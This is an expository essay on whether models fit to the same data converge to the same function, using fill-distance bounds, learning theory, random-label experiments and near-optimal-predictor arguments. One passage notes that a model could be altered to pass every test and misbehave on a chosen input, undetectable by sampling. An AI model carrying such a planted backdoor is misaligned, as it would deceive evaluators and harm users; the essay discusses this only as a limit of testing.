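# Whether different models that fit the same large dataset learn the same function

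## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A trained machine-learning model computes a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a set of probabilities for the next word. To produce this function, developers choose an architecture (the fixed plan of the computation), collect a large set of examples, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the architecture) until the outputs match the examples. Two teams with the same examples can make different choices at nearly every other step. A common claim is that with enough data and a large enough model, both teams will end up with the same function despite those choices.

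After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, James Betker wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that he had observed almost any sufficiently large model, trained long enough on the same dataset, "converges to the same point". He reported that large convolutional networks that generate images by diffusion (removing noise in steps) produced the same images as generators built on transformers, and that models that build an image piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models. Betker inferred that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, so names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" really refer to datasets. The post gives no measurements of how similar the images were. It circulated again in April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted most of it on his blog.

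Some readers objected that architecture plainly matters, because a network with no way to relate one word of a text to another will not match a transformer, however much text it is trained on. In reply, Betker narrowed his claim considerably. He had meant two networks with the same basic components, both large enough and both trained for long enough, and by "behaviour" he had meant the typical, or mean, response. He offered a bet comparing two pairs of models. The first pair is a transformer and a Mamba model (an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention), both trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The second pair is two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. All four must reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Betker expected nearly identical average responses from the first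 pair and quite different ones from the second.

That may well be right, but it is a much smaller claim. Equalising the MMLU scores removes in advance one way architectures differ, and comparing typical responses leaves out the rare ones.

### What people infer from it

The claim also matters to people on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running debate about the dangers of advanced AI, because it bears on one argument for danger. According to that argument, a great many different systems would pass the same training tests, and most of them are not what the developers had in mind, so the developers cannot know what they will get. Defenders of convergence reply that the argument should count functions rather than settings of the weights. A great many settings pass the tests, but training favours simple functions, and those settings may all compute roughly the same one. They infer that a developer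 can predict a good deal about a model by looking at its data, and that the hard problem is choosing the data. Their critics accept that training favours simplicity to some degree, but ask why the simplest function that fits should be a safe one.

The defenders' case depends on that tendency. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum essay on their side of the debate, states explicitly that an exact fit is not enough. A function can reproduce every example pair and still give nonsense on other inputs, and models with only slightly more parameters than examples do behave that way. Much larger models do better, and the essay's explanation is that they have room for simpler functions that also fit.

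Another forum post, *generalization and infinite width*, has a theorem close to the part of Betker's claim about size. It applies to networks learning a yes-or-no function. If training at some moderate width (the number of units in a layer, here polynomial in the size of the problem) generalises after polynomially many examples, then every sufficiently wide network also generalises after polynomially many. Networks that nearly match the same target nearly match each other, so beyond a certain width, adding more makes little difference to the function learned. But the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement unless training can learn the target at some such moderate width.

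Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, takes the opposite side, arguing that model identity is a convention because finite data never settle what a model does. Two systems can give the same outputs on a dataset of any size and still differ on an untried input. Glukhov bases this on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, including one that matches the data but behaves unexpectedly between data points. Testing can therefore show that two models differ, but not that they are equivalent. Glukhov's concern is partly practical, since someone could alter a model so that it passes every test and misbehaves on one chosen input, and the EU's AI Act requires "identification and traceability" of AI systems without defining what makes two systems the same. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What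 You Eat*, similarly argue that standard testing is too weak to give assurances about the safety of widely deployed systems, because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and so generalise differently.

Glukhov is right about which functions exist, but his argument does not show whether training ever finds the odd ones. Betker described what training found, which cannot rule out odd behaviour on inputs he never looked at. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "same". Glukhov asks anyone who treats two models as equivalent to state the region of inputs and how much difference they tolerate, which is a reasonable place to start.

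### Functions, weights and losses

Write $f_w$ for the function that an architecture computes when its weights are $w$. The examples are pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ of an input and a recorded answer, and they come from a data distribution $D$, the probability distribution behind both the training examples and any fresh test examples. A loss $\ell$ scores how bad an output is. The training error is the average loss on the examples at hand, and the population loss is the expected loss over the whole distribution:

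$$\hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad L(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

A model has zero training error, or interpolates the data, if it gives the recorded answer on every training example. An architecture is expressive if, with enough parameters, it can approximate any function of the relevant kind. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed is the smallest change a developer can make, and it is enough to produce different weights.

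Different weights need not mean a different function. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=2\max(0,x)-3\max(0,x-1).$$

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, each together with its incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the list of weights but leaves the sum of the units' contributions, and so the network's function, unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and in a deeper network every hidden layer has its own. Glukhov adds continuous symmetries, such as rotations of an embedding space that preserve all the dot products. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* states, in statistical terms, that input–output behaviour can at most identify the group of all weight settings that give exactly the same input–output mapping.

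So distance between weights is a poor guide. Average the weights of the network above with those of its swapped copy and the result is $-\max(0,x-0.5)$. At $x=1$ both original networks give 2 and the average gives $-0.5$. The same confusion turns up in casual discussion. When ThinkBeat, in *Ask HN*, asked whether language models that see the same data will converge in their responses, one answer was that they would do so only if training drove the error to zero, since random starting values leave the weights different. The weights will indeed differ. The responses might still be identical, and the claim is about those. (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes a separate claim, that the internal representations of models converge as they grow.)

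### How far apart are two functions?

Three measures of disagreement cover most of the theory and the experiments. For models $f$ and $g$ with numerical outputs, take the expected squared difference:

$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\|f(x)-g(x)\|^2.$$

For classifiers, take the share of inputs on which the predicted labels differ:

$$d_{\mathrm{lab}}(f,g)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{label}_f(x)\neq \text{label}_g(x)\big].$$

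For models that output probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$, language models among them, take the expected KL divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if an answer has zero probability under $q$ but not under $p$.

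Two models can look similar by one measure and different by another. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 51% on every picture and another gives it 49%, with the remaining probability on "dog". Their labels differ on every picture, but their KL divergence is only about 0.0008 (in natural-log units). If the second model gives "cat" 99% instead, the labels agree on every picture, but the divergence is about 1.57. Neither a 95% agreement rate nor a small average divergence is therefore enough on its own to show that two models learned the same function.

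All these measures are averages over $D$, which weakens Glukhov's point about testing. No finite test can show that two functions are equal, but a random sample can bound how often they differ. If two classifiers disagree on more than 0.03% of the distribution, the chance that they agree on all of 10,000 fresh random inputs is below 5%. Agreement on the sample can't rule out problems in the remaining 0.03%, which is where deliberately planted misbehaviour would be.

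### The claim as a limit

With these terms the strong form of the claim becomes a statement that can be true or false. Take any two training procedures, with any architectures and seeds, that are expressive enough to reach zero training error. Give both the same $n$ examples from $D$, let the models grow with $n$ if they need to, and call the resulting functions $f_n$ and $g_n$. The claim says that for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$,

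$$\Pr\big[d(f_n,g_n)>\varepsilon\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Stated like this, the claim is false. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and let the correct answer to $x$ be $x$ itself. Place the examples at $0, \tfrac1n, \tfrac2n,\dots,1$. One model learns the straight line $f(x)=x$. The other learns $g_n(x)=x+z_n(x)$, where $z_n$ is a zigzag that is 0 at every example, rises to 1 halfway to the next and falls back to 0. Both have zero training error, but they differ at every input that is not an example, and their expected squared difference is $\tfrac13$ however many examples there are. A network built from units of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$ can compute both functions exactly. The examples don't need to be evenly spaced, because a zigzag fits between any two neighbouring points.

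More data did not help because the second function could get steeper. The slope of the zigzag is $2n$, so it doubles each time the gaps halve. If slopes cannot exceed some fixed limit, the height of the zigzag has to shrink along with the gaps.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes the same point by counting. A polynomial of degree 500,000 that passes through 50,000 data points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left. More of the functions that fit will generalise badly than well, and a real network is in a similar position. Yet trained networks usually generalise well, so something other than fit to the data must determine which function they learn.

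A true version of the claim therefore needs more than its usual wording supplies. The assumptions, spelled out, are these:

1. The examples lie close together everywhere that the comparison looks. On a line this is cheap. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no dataset comes near to filling a space of that many dimensions.
2. Each input has one correct answer, and the records give it without error. If some labels are wrong, a model with zero training error has to reproduce the mistakes too.
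3. Both models really do fit every example. Expressiveness only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and the optimiser still has to find them.
4. Something keeps both functions from swinging about between the examples. The usual name for it is inductive bias: whatever in the architecture and the training procedure favours some fitting functions over others. Where the data leave gaps, the two biases also have to favour the same function, and two procedures can each prefer something simple without preferring the same thing.
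5. The comparison uses the data distribution. An input that $D$ makes impossible adds nothing to any of the averages above, so two models can have zero disagreement and still treat that input in opposite ways.

An argument that two models learn nearly the same function does not have to assume that they fit the data exactly. If both come close to the lowest population loss that any function could reach, and only one function reaches it, they must be close to each other. This argument suits Betker's generative models better, because a language model cannot reach zero training error on ordinary text. The same opening words appear in the data with different continuations, and no single prediction can be certain of all of them.

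## How densely sampled data pins down a smooth function

The zigzag would be impossible with infinitely many examples that included points arbitrarily close to every point of the region. Such a set of points is called dense, and two continuous functions that agree on a dense set are equal. To see why, take any input $x$ and a sequence of points $x_1,x_2,\dots$ from the dense set that approaches it. Continuity gives $f(x)=\lim f(x_k)=\lim g(x_k)=g(x)$. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 are dense in that interval, so a continuous function's values at the fractions determine the whole function.

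Much less data is enough to determine an analytic function. A function of one variable is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Two analytic functions on an interval are equal if they agree on a set with a limit point in the interval, which is a point that other members of the set come arbitrarily close to. On the interval from −1 to 1, agreement at ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on is enough, because those points converge to 0. This can fail for functions that have derivatives of every order but are not analytic. For example, the function that is 0 for $x\le 0$ and $e^{-1/x}$ for $x>0$ has derivatives of every order and agrees with the zero function for $x\le 0$, but differs from it for $x>0$.

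Neither theorem applies to a training set, because a finite set of points, however large, has no limit point and is not dense in any interval. For example, the analytic functions $x$ and $x+\sin(\pi n x)$ agree at $0,\tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,1$ but differ between these points. Increasing $n$ doesn't make the theorems apply, because they compare one fixed pair of functions, while a developer who collects more data trains a new pair. The second theorem also excludes ReLU networks, which are built from units of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, because their functions have corners.

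### A bound for finitely many examples

A finite set of examples does have a largest gap. The fill distance of examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a region $\Omega$ is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest example:

$$h=\sup_{x\in\Omega}\ \min_{i}\ \|x-x_i\|.$$

Models that fit the same data are guaranteed to agree only if the largest gap between examples shrinks towards zero. Iske (2025) explains why in *On the Convergence of Irregular Sampling in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. If some ball never receives an example, a function can be zero everywhere except for a bump inside that ball, and no amount of data from elsewhere will distinguish it from the zero function.

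Now suppose that neither $f$ nor $g$ has slope greater than $L$, so that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Let $x$ be any input and $x_i$ its nearest example. Both functions fit the example, so $f(x_i)=g(x_i)$ and

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le |f(x)-f(x_i)|+|g(x_i)-g(x)|\le 2Lh.$$

In the zigzag example $2Lh$ never falls below 2, however many examples there are. More data forces agreement only if $Lh$ goes to zero.

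The factor of 2 is the best possible. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, work out exactly how much freedom a slope limit leaves. Every function that fits the data with slope at most $L$ lies between a lower and an upper envelope,

$$\max_i\big(y_i-L\|x-x_i\|\big)\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ \min_i\big(y_i+L\|x-x_i\|\big),$$

and both envelopes fit the data with slope at most $L$ themselves. If every recorded answer is 0, the envelopes are $2Lh$ apart in the middle of the largest gap. The data can also leave much less room. For the evenly spaced examples with correct answer $x$, a limit of $L=1$ makes the envelopes coincide, so the straight line is the only fit. At $L=3$ they are $\tfrac2n$ apart halfway between neighbouring examples. These extreme functions are well within the reach of ordinary architectures: Petersen and Zech construct ReLU networks that compute both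 envelopes exactly (with distance measured as the sum of the coordinate differences), using a width proportional to the number of examples times the number of input coordinates.

A dataset gives only a minimum for $L$, because a function that fits it must be at least as steep as the steepest line between two examples. The bound is therefore conditional on a maximum for $L$ that the examples can't determine.

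For classifiers, the same reasoning gives a condition under which models agree exactly. Suppose a model outputs a score with slope at most $L$, the label is the score's sign, and the score is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every training example. Any input closer than $1/L$ to an example must receive that example's label, so if $h<1/L$, all such classifiers give identical labels everywhere. Such classifiers can exist only if examples of opposite classes lie at least $2/L$ apart, which rules out classes that blend gradually into each other.

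### What extra smoothness buys

A slope limit constrains only the first derivative. If higher derivatives are under control too, a function that is zero at all the examples has even less room to rise between them. A sampling inequality puts a number on this. Ehring, Vogel and Haasdonk (2025), in *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation*, use one that, applied to the difference $f-g$ of two fitting functions in $d$ dimensions, reads

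$$\max_x|f(x)-g(x)|\le C\,h^{\tau-d/2}\,|f-g|_\tau .$$

Here $|f-g|_\tau$ measures the overall size of the order-$\tau$ derivatives of $f-g$, and $C$ does not depend on the functions or the examples. With two inputs and $\tau=5$, the exponent is 4, so halving the fill distance divides this bound by 16 but only halves the slope bound.

The main use of such inequalities is in kernel interpolation. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and it comes with a family of functions and a norm that measures how rough each of them is. The method solves a system of linear equations to find the function with the smallest norm among those in the family that fit the data. How fast the result approaches the target depends on the kernel. For kernels whose families have $s$ orders of smoothness, *Improving Learning of Green's Functions Through Kernel Decomposition* (2026) gives an error factor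 proportional to $h^{s-d/2}$. For the Gaussian kernel on a cube, away from the cube's faces, the factor is proportional to $e^{-c/h}$, so halving $h$ squares the exponential, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001. Functions in the Gaussian family are analytic, so this bound is about the closest finite counterpart to the theorem on limit points.

These rates weaken quickly as inputs are added. The sampling inequality requires more than $d/2$ orders of smoothness and examples that are already dense. With ten inputs, $\tau$ must be at least 6, and the condition that Ehring and colleagues give then requires a fill distance of less than about 1/2,900 of the region's diameter. Without extra assumptions, there may be no useful rate. Iske notes that kernel interpolation can converge arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of errors that shrinks to zero, one can choose a target and a sequence of ever-denser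 sample points for which the error, in the kernel's norm, shrinks no faster.

Still, a result by Ehring and colleagues comes close to the convergence claim itself. They prove that interpolation with Sobolev kernels (a standard class, whose families consist of functions with a set number of derivatives) approaches every continuous target in mean square, even one outside the kernel's family, as long as the examples fill a bounded region evenly. Two Sobolev kernels of different smoothness generally give different functions on any finite dataset, but with error-free data both approach the same target and therefore each other. These methods are expressive and fit the data exactly, yet they can converge because each has a fixed rule for choosing among the fits, which excludes the smooth zigzags that the same family also contains.

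The smoothness assumption can be checked by tracking the norm of the interpolant as data accumulate, because the norm stays bounded exactly when the target belongs to the kernel's family. Ehring and colleagues report that in many applications the norm keeps growing while the interpolants still converge at each point, so the method can still work when the check fails.

### The cost of dimension

All of these bounds depend on $h$, and keeping $h$ small takes many examples in high dimensions. Take the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and measure distance by the largest coordinate difference (the maximum norm). For $h=0.05$, each example covers a cube of side 0.1, so a grid needs ten points along each axis, or $10^d$ in total. That is 10 points for $d=1$, 1,000 for $d=3$ and $10^{10}$ for $d=10$. No other arrangement needs fewer points, because each point covers at most $0.1^d$ of the volume. If slopes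 are at most 1, even the $10^{10}$ examples for $d=10$ guarantee only that two fits agree to within 0.1.

Random examples cover the cube less efficiently than a grid. If the ten-dimensional cube is divided into $10^{10}$ cells of side 0.1, it takes about $2.4\times10^{11}$ random draws on average to put an example in every cell. Even then, the fill distance is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1, twice that of the grid.

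More generally, the fill distance of $n$ evenly spread points shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions, which is one form of the curse of dimensionality. The error in the sampling inequality then falls like $n^{-(\tau/d-1/2)}$, so smoothness can make up for dimension if $\tau$ grows in proportion to $d$. For a function of ten inputs with $\tau=10$, the error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. A function of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph would need about as many derivatives as inputs to match that rate, and nobody has a reason to expect the rule that tells cats from dogs to be that smooth.

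The usual reply is that real inputs occupy a tiny part of the space. Almost every setting of the pixels gives static, and photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, as when the camera moves, the light changes or the cat turns its head. If the possible inputs form a smooth surface of dimension $m$ inside the larger space, the fill distance only has to be small on that surface. The two-line proof above still works, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the region. Ehring and colleagues cite a result that the rates for Sobolev kernels carry over to smooth closed surfaces. Petersen and Zech show that the network size needed to approximate a function on such a surface depends on $m$, and that the number of coordinates affects only the constants.

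Data on a lower-dimensional surface takes fewer examples to cover, but how many fewer depends on the surface's dimension. A million examples, placed as well as possible, reach a fill distance of $h=0.05$ on a six-dimensional unit cube. On a twenty-dimensional one, they give only about two points per axis and a fill distance of 0.25. Dense coverage can therefore explain much of the agreement between models only if the surface has very few dimensions. Even then, the bound applies only to inputs on the surface.

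### Counting functions instead of covering the space

Covering arguments are used to show that models agree on every input. Learning theory is used to show only that they agree on most inputs drawn from the data distribution $D$, but it can do so without assumptions about smoothness or dimension.

Let $H$ be a finite set of candidate functions, usually called hypotheses. Assume that one of them is the true labelling and that the records contain no errors. Say that a hypothesis is bad if it mislabels more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$. The chance that one particular bad hypothesis fits $n$ independent examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad ones, so the chance that any of them fits is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

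$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Once the sample is large enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits the data is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Wherever two of these hypotheses disagree, at least one is wrong, so any two disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of inputs, regardless of how the developer picked them.

Take $2^{1000}$ hypotheses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and set $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 693, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, and 70,000 examples are enough to ensure that any two hypotheses that fit them all disagree on at most 2% of inputs. This figure depends on the labels being error-free. Petersen and Zech prove the general version, which bounds the gap between training error and population loss for every hypothesis at once, whether or not any of them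 is correct. It has $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and requires about 3.5 million examples for the same numbers.

A network architecture with a billion 16-bit weights also defines a finite class, with at most $2^{16\times10^9}$ members. The formula now gives about $1.1\times10^{12}$ examples, or roughly 1,100 per weight. The confidence term is negligible at this scale, because setting $\delta=10^{-100}$ would add only about 23,000 examples.

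Counting the functions in a class doesn't work when the weights can be any real number, because the class is then infinite. The standard replacement is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in the plane in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For error-free labels, the VC dimension replaces $\ln|H|$ in the bound above, up to constants and a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

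The VC dimension often tracks the number of parameters, but not always. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension. For networks of threshold units with $W$ weights, the VC dimension is at most of order $W\log W$. A finite VC dimension is necessary to guarantee, for every data distribution, that functions fitting the same data mostly agree. If a class can label some set of $2n$ points in every possible way, and the data distribution $D$ is uniform over those points, then at least half of them remain unseen after $n$ examples. The class then contains two functions that fit the examples and disagree on every unseen point.

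### Networks that can fit random labels

Large networks can do exactly that on the datasets people train them on. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took standard image classifiers and replaced every training label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they left the training settings as they were. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and it took them only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. These are the results without explicit regularisation (added measures meant to discourage overfitting):

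| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

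Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks also reached zero training error when the team replaced the pictures with random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a simple construction that shows how few weights this takes. They project every example onto one direction in the input space, chosen so that each example becomes a different number, and place one ReLU unit just before each number. Working from the smallest number to the largest, they set each unit's output weight so that the network gives the next example its assigned answer. For $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates, this takes $d$ weights for the direction, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights, or $2n+d$ in all. The resulting function is the same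 zigzag as before, now running along one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with 3,072 numbers per image. A network built by this construction needs only 123,072 weights to give all 60,000 images any labels, provided that no image appears twice. One setting of those weights labels every image correctly, and another labels every training image correctly but every test image incorrectly. Both have zero training error, yet they disagree on every test image. Petersen and Zech state more generally that if an architecture can fit more points than the training set contains, then for any unseen input and any answer, some perfect fit gives that answer.

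So the counting bound is not useful for networks of this size, and neither are similar bounds. For example, Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. Here it is close to 1, its maximum, so the resulting bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment also counts against the objection that training may never reach the wild functions an architecture can express, which would make the effective class much smaller. If the reachable functions formed a class small enough for the theory to apply, training error would stay near test error even on random labels. Instead, training error was near zero and test error was at chance, with the same training procedure that works on true labels.

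The classical theorems still hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that these theorems give the conditions for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, and that a class too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is actually used on. The table supports this, since the Inception network that memorised noise also reached 85.75% on real labels. But the experiment does rule out any explanation based on the size of the class alone.

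Later work suggests that memorisation takes even fewer weights. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024), which surveys this work, cites a result that a deep ReLU network needs only on the order of $d+\sqrt N$ weights to fit any labels on $N$ well-separated points. With so few weights, their values must be stored to many digits. If each weight has 16 bits, $W$ weights give at most $2^{16W}$ functions, while $N$ yes-or-no labels have $2^N$ combinations, so at least $N/16$ weights are necessary.

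By the same arithmetic, denser data guarantees convergence only if the models' expressiveness grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed network of a billion 16-bit weights can't fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels on more than 16 billion examples, and by about a trillion error-free examples, every perfect fit is within 1% of the truth. But the convergence claim requires models expressive enough to fit whatever data they get, which usually means letting the network grow with the dataset. Then $\ln|H|$ grows as fast as $n$ and the bound never becomes useful. In the covering argument, $L$ grows too, because a larger network can represent steeper functions.

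One solution would be to use a network no bigger than the data require. Dirksen and colleagues show that this can be much smaller than the worst case suggests. They cover each of two classes with balls that stay clear of the other class, then build a network whose size depends on the number and extent of the balls and the separation between the classes, but not on the number of examples. Their result even extends to infinite sets. For data like that, a developer could fix the size of the network and keep collecting examples, and the counting argument would apply in full. In practice, developers have moved towards networks larger than the data require, and any agreement between those has to come from how training chooses among the possible fits.

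The last step of the counting argument still works, because it requires only a value for $\varepsilon$, which we can get from a test set. With regularisation, the small Inception network labelled 89.05% of the test images correctly. Two networks with that score are each wrong on 10.95% of the images, so they can disagree on at most 21.9%, however they were trained. For two of the one-layer networks in the table, the same calculation gives a limit of 98.98%.

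## Why near-optimal predictors must agree

Comparing each model with the recorded labels works well only when every input has one correct answer. Suppose it rains on 30% of days with a certain weather chart, and two identical models give rain a probability of 0.3 on those days. Scored against what happens (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), each has an expected squared error of 0.21. From those errors alone, we can conclude only that the expected squared difference between the models is at most 0.84, when it is actually zero. Comparing both models with the best possible prediction instead of the outcome gives a much tighter bound. This works because the usual losses have only one best prediction.

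### One best prediction for each input

Under squared loss, the best prediction for an input $x$ is the conditional mean $m(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$, the average answer among all cases with that input. For a yes-or-no outcome recorded as 1 or 0, this is the probability of a yes. To see why nothing else does as well, write $f(x)-y$ as $(f(x)-m(x))+(m(x)-y)$ and square it. For a fixed input, $f(x)-m(x)$ is just a number and $m(x)-y$ averages to zero, so the cross term drops out:

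$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-m(x))^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(m(x)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the randomness in the answers, which no model can reduce. The rest is the excess loss of $f$, which equals the expected squared distance between $f$ and $m$. It is zero only if $f$ and $m$ are equal on all inputs except a set with total probability zero. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses this as a test. If data show that a model has a higher expected squared error than another, it can't be giving the true probabilities.

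Now let $f$ and $g$ have excess losses $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. Since $(a-b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$ for any two numbers,

$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)\le 2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2).$$

The two sides are equal when the models miss by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true chance of rain is 30%, and one model always predicts 20% while the other always predicts 40%, each has an excess loss of 0.01 and the squared difference between their predictions is 0.04.

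Developers train language models and most classifiers with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. Let $p$ be the true conditional distribution of answers and $q$ the model's. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[-\ln q(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E\big[-\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q).$$

The excess loss is now the expected KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the model's prediction. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the true conditional distribution is the only optimal predictor, again except on inputs of probability zero.

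Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on how far apart two models can be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality it is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with KL in nats (natural-log units). Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Adding the two models' distances from the truth gives

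$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}.$$

If two models each have an excess loss of 0.02 nats, each is within 0.1 of the truth on average, so they are within 0.2 of each other on average. Models can disagree this much. For example, if a coin is fair and one model gives heads 60% while the other gives it 40%, each has an excess loss of about 0.0204 nats and the distance between them is 0.2.

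The KL divergence between the two models has no such bound. Suppose the answer is always "a". A model that gives "a" a probability of 1 has no excess loss, and a second model that gives "a" 99% and "b" 1% has an excess loss of only 0.01 nats. But the KL divergence between them is infinite in one direction, because the first model gives "b" a probability of 0 and the second does not.

The bound also applies to one prediction at a time. Over 1,000 flips of the fair coin, one of the two models predicts about 600 heads and the other about 400, so a sequence that is typical under one is almost never typical under the other. A language model's reported loss is usually an average per token (a word or piece of a word), and excess losses add up over a text. At 0.02 nats per token, 1,000 tokens come to 20 nats, where Pinsker's bound is above 1 and so gives no information. Two language models can therefore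 give nearly the same probabilities for each next token and still give very different probabilities to whole documents.

A harder problem is that nobody knows a language model's excess loss. A test set gives a good estimate of the model's population loss, but not of the lowest loss any function could reach on ordinary text. Finding that two models have equal losses doesn't show that they agree, since the 60% and 40% models have exactly the same loss on the fair coin.

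### Comparing two models with their average

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, get around this by comparing two models with their own average, $\bar f=\tfrac12(f+g)$. Write $r_1=f(x)-y$ and $r_2=g(x)-y$ for the two errors. The error of the average is $\bar r=\tfrac12(r_1+r_2)$, and the difference between the models' outputs is $r_1-r_2$. For any two numbers, $(r_1-r_2)^2+(r_1+r_2)^2=2r_1^2+2r_2^2$. Replacing $(r_1+r_2)^2$ with $4\bar r^2$ and taking expectations gives the midpoint identity:

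$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f)+\mathrm{MSE}(g)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big),$$

where MSE is the population squared loss. Put differently, averaging two models brings the loss below the mean of their two losses by exactly a quarter of their disagreement. If each model has a loss of 0.10 and their average has a loss of 0.08, then their disagreement is 0.08. Researchers already used a more general version to explain why ensembles (combinations of several models) do better than their members. Eaton and colleagues use it in reverse. If averaging two models can't help much, the models can't differ much.

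How much averaging could help depends on what else the architecture can do. Let $R(H)$ be the lowest loss in a class $H$ of functions that contains the average. The average can't do better than $R(H)$, so

$$d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)\le 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f)-R(H)\big)+2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(g)-R(H)\big).$$

If $H$ contains every function, this is the earlier bound, $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$. It also holds for much smaller $H$, such as the set of linear models with a fixed set of inputs, because the average of two linear models is linear. Two linear models whose losses are both within 0.001 of the best linear model's loss disagree by at most 0.004, even if the best linear model predicts poorly.

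Near-optimal predictors need not agree if the class doesn't contain their average. Suppose the correct answer is always 0 and the class contains only the constant functions 1 and −1. Both have a loss of 1, the best in the class, and their disagreement is 4. Their average, the constant 0, has zero loss, but it isn't in the class.

### Stacks of models

To build an ensemble by stacking, a developer trains $k$ base models separately and then uses linear regression to find the best weighted sum of their outputs. Suppose a second developer does the same with $k$ new base models from the same training process. The average of the two stacks is a weighted sum of all $2k$ base models, so it can't beat the best such sum.

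Let $\bar R_k$ be the expected loss of the best weighted sum of $k$ base models. Since all $2k$ models come from the same process, each developer's set is a random half of the pool. Each stack therefore has an expected loss of $\bar R_k$, and the best sum over the pool has an expected loss of $\bar R_{2k}$. Putting these into the bound above gives

$$\mathbb E\big[d_{\mathrm{sq}}(f,g)\big]\le 4\big(\bar R_k-\bar R_{2k}\big).$$

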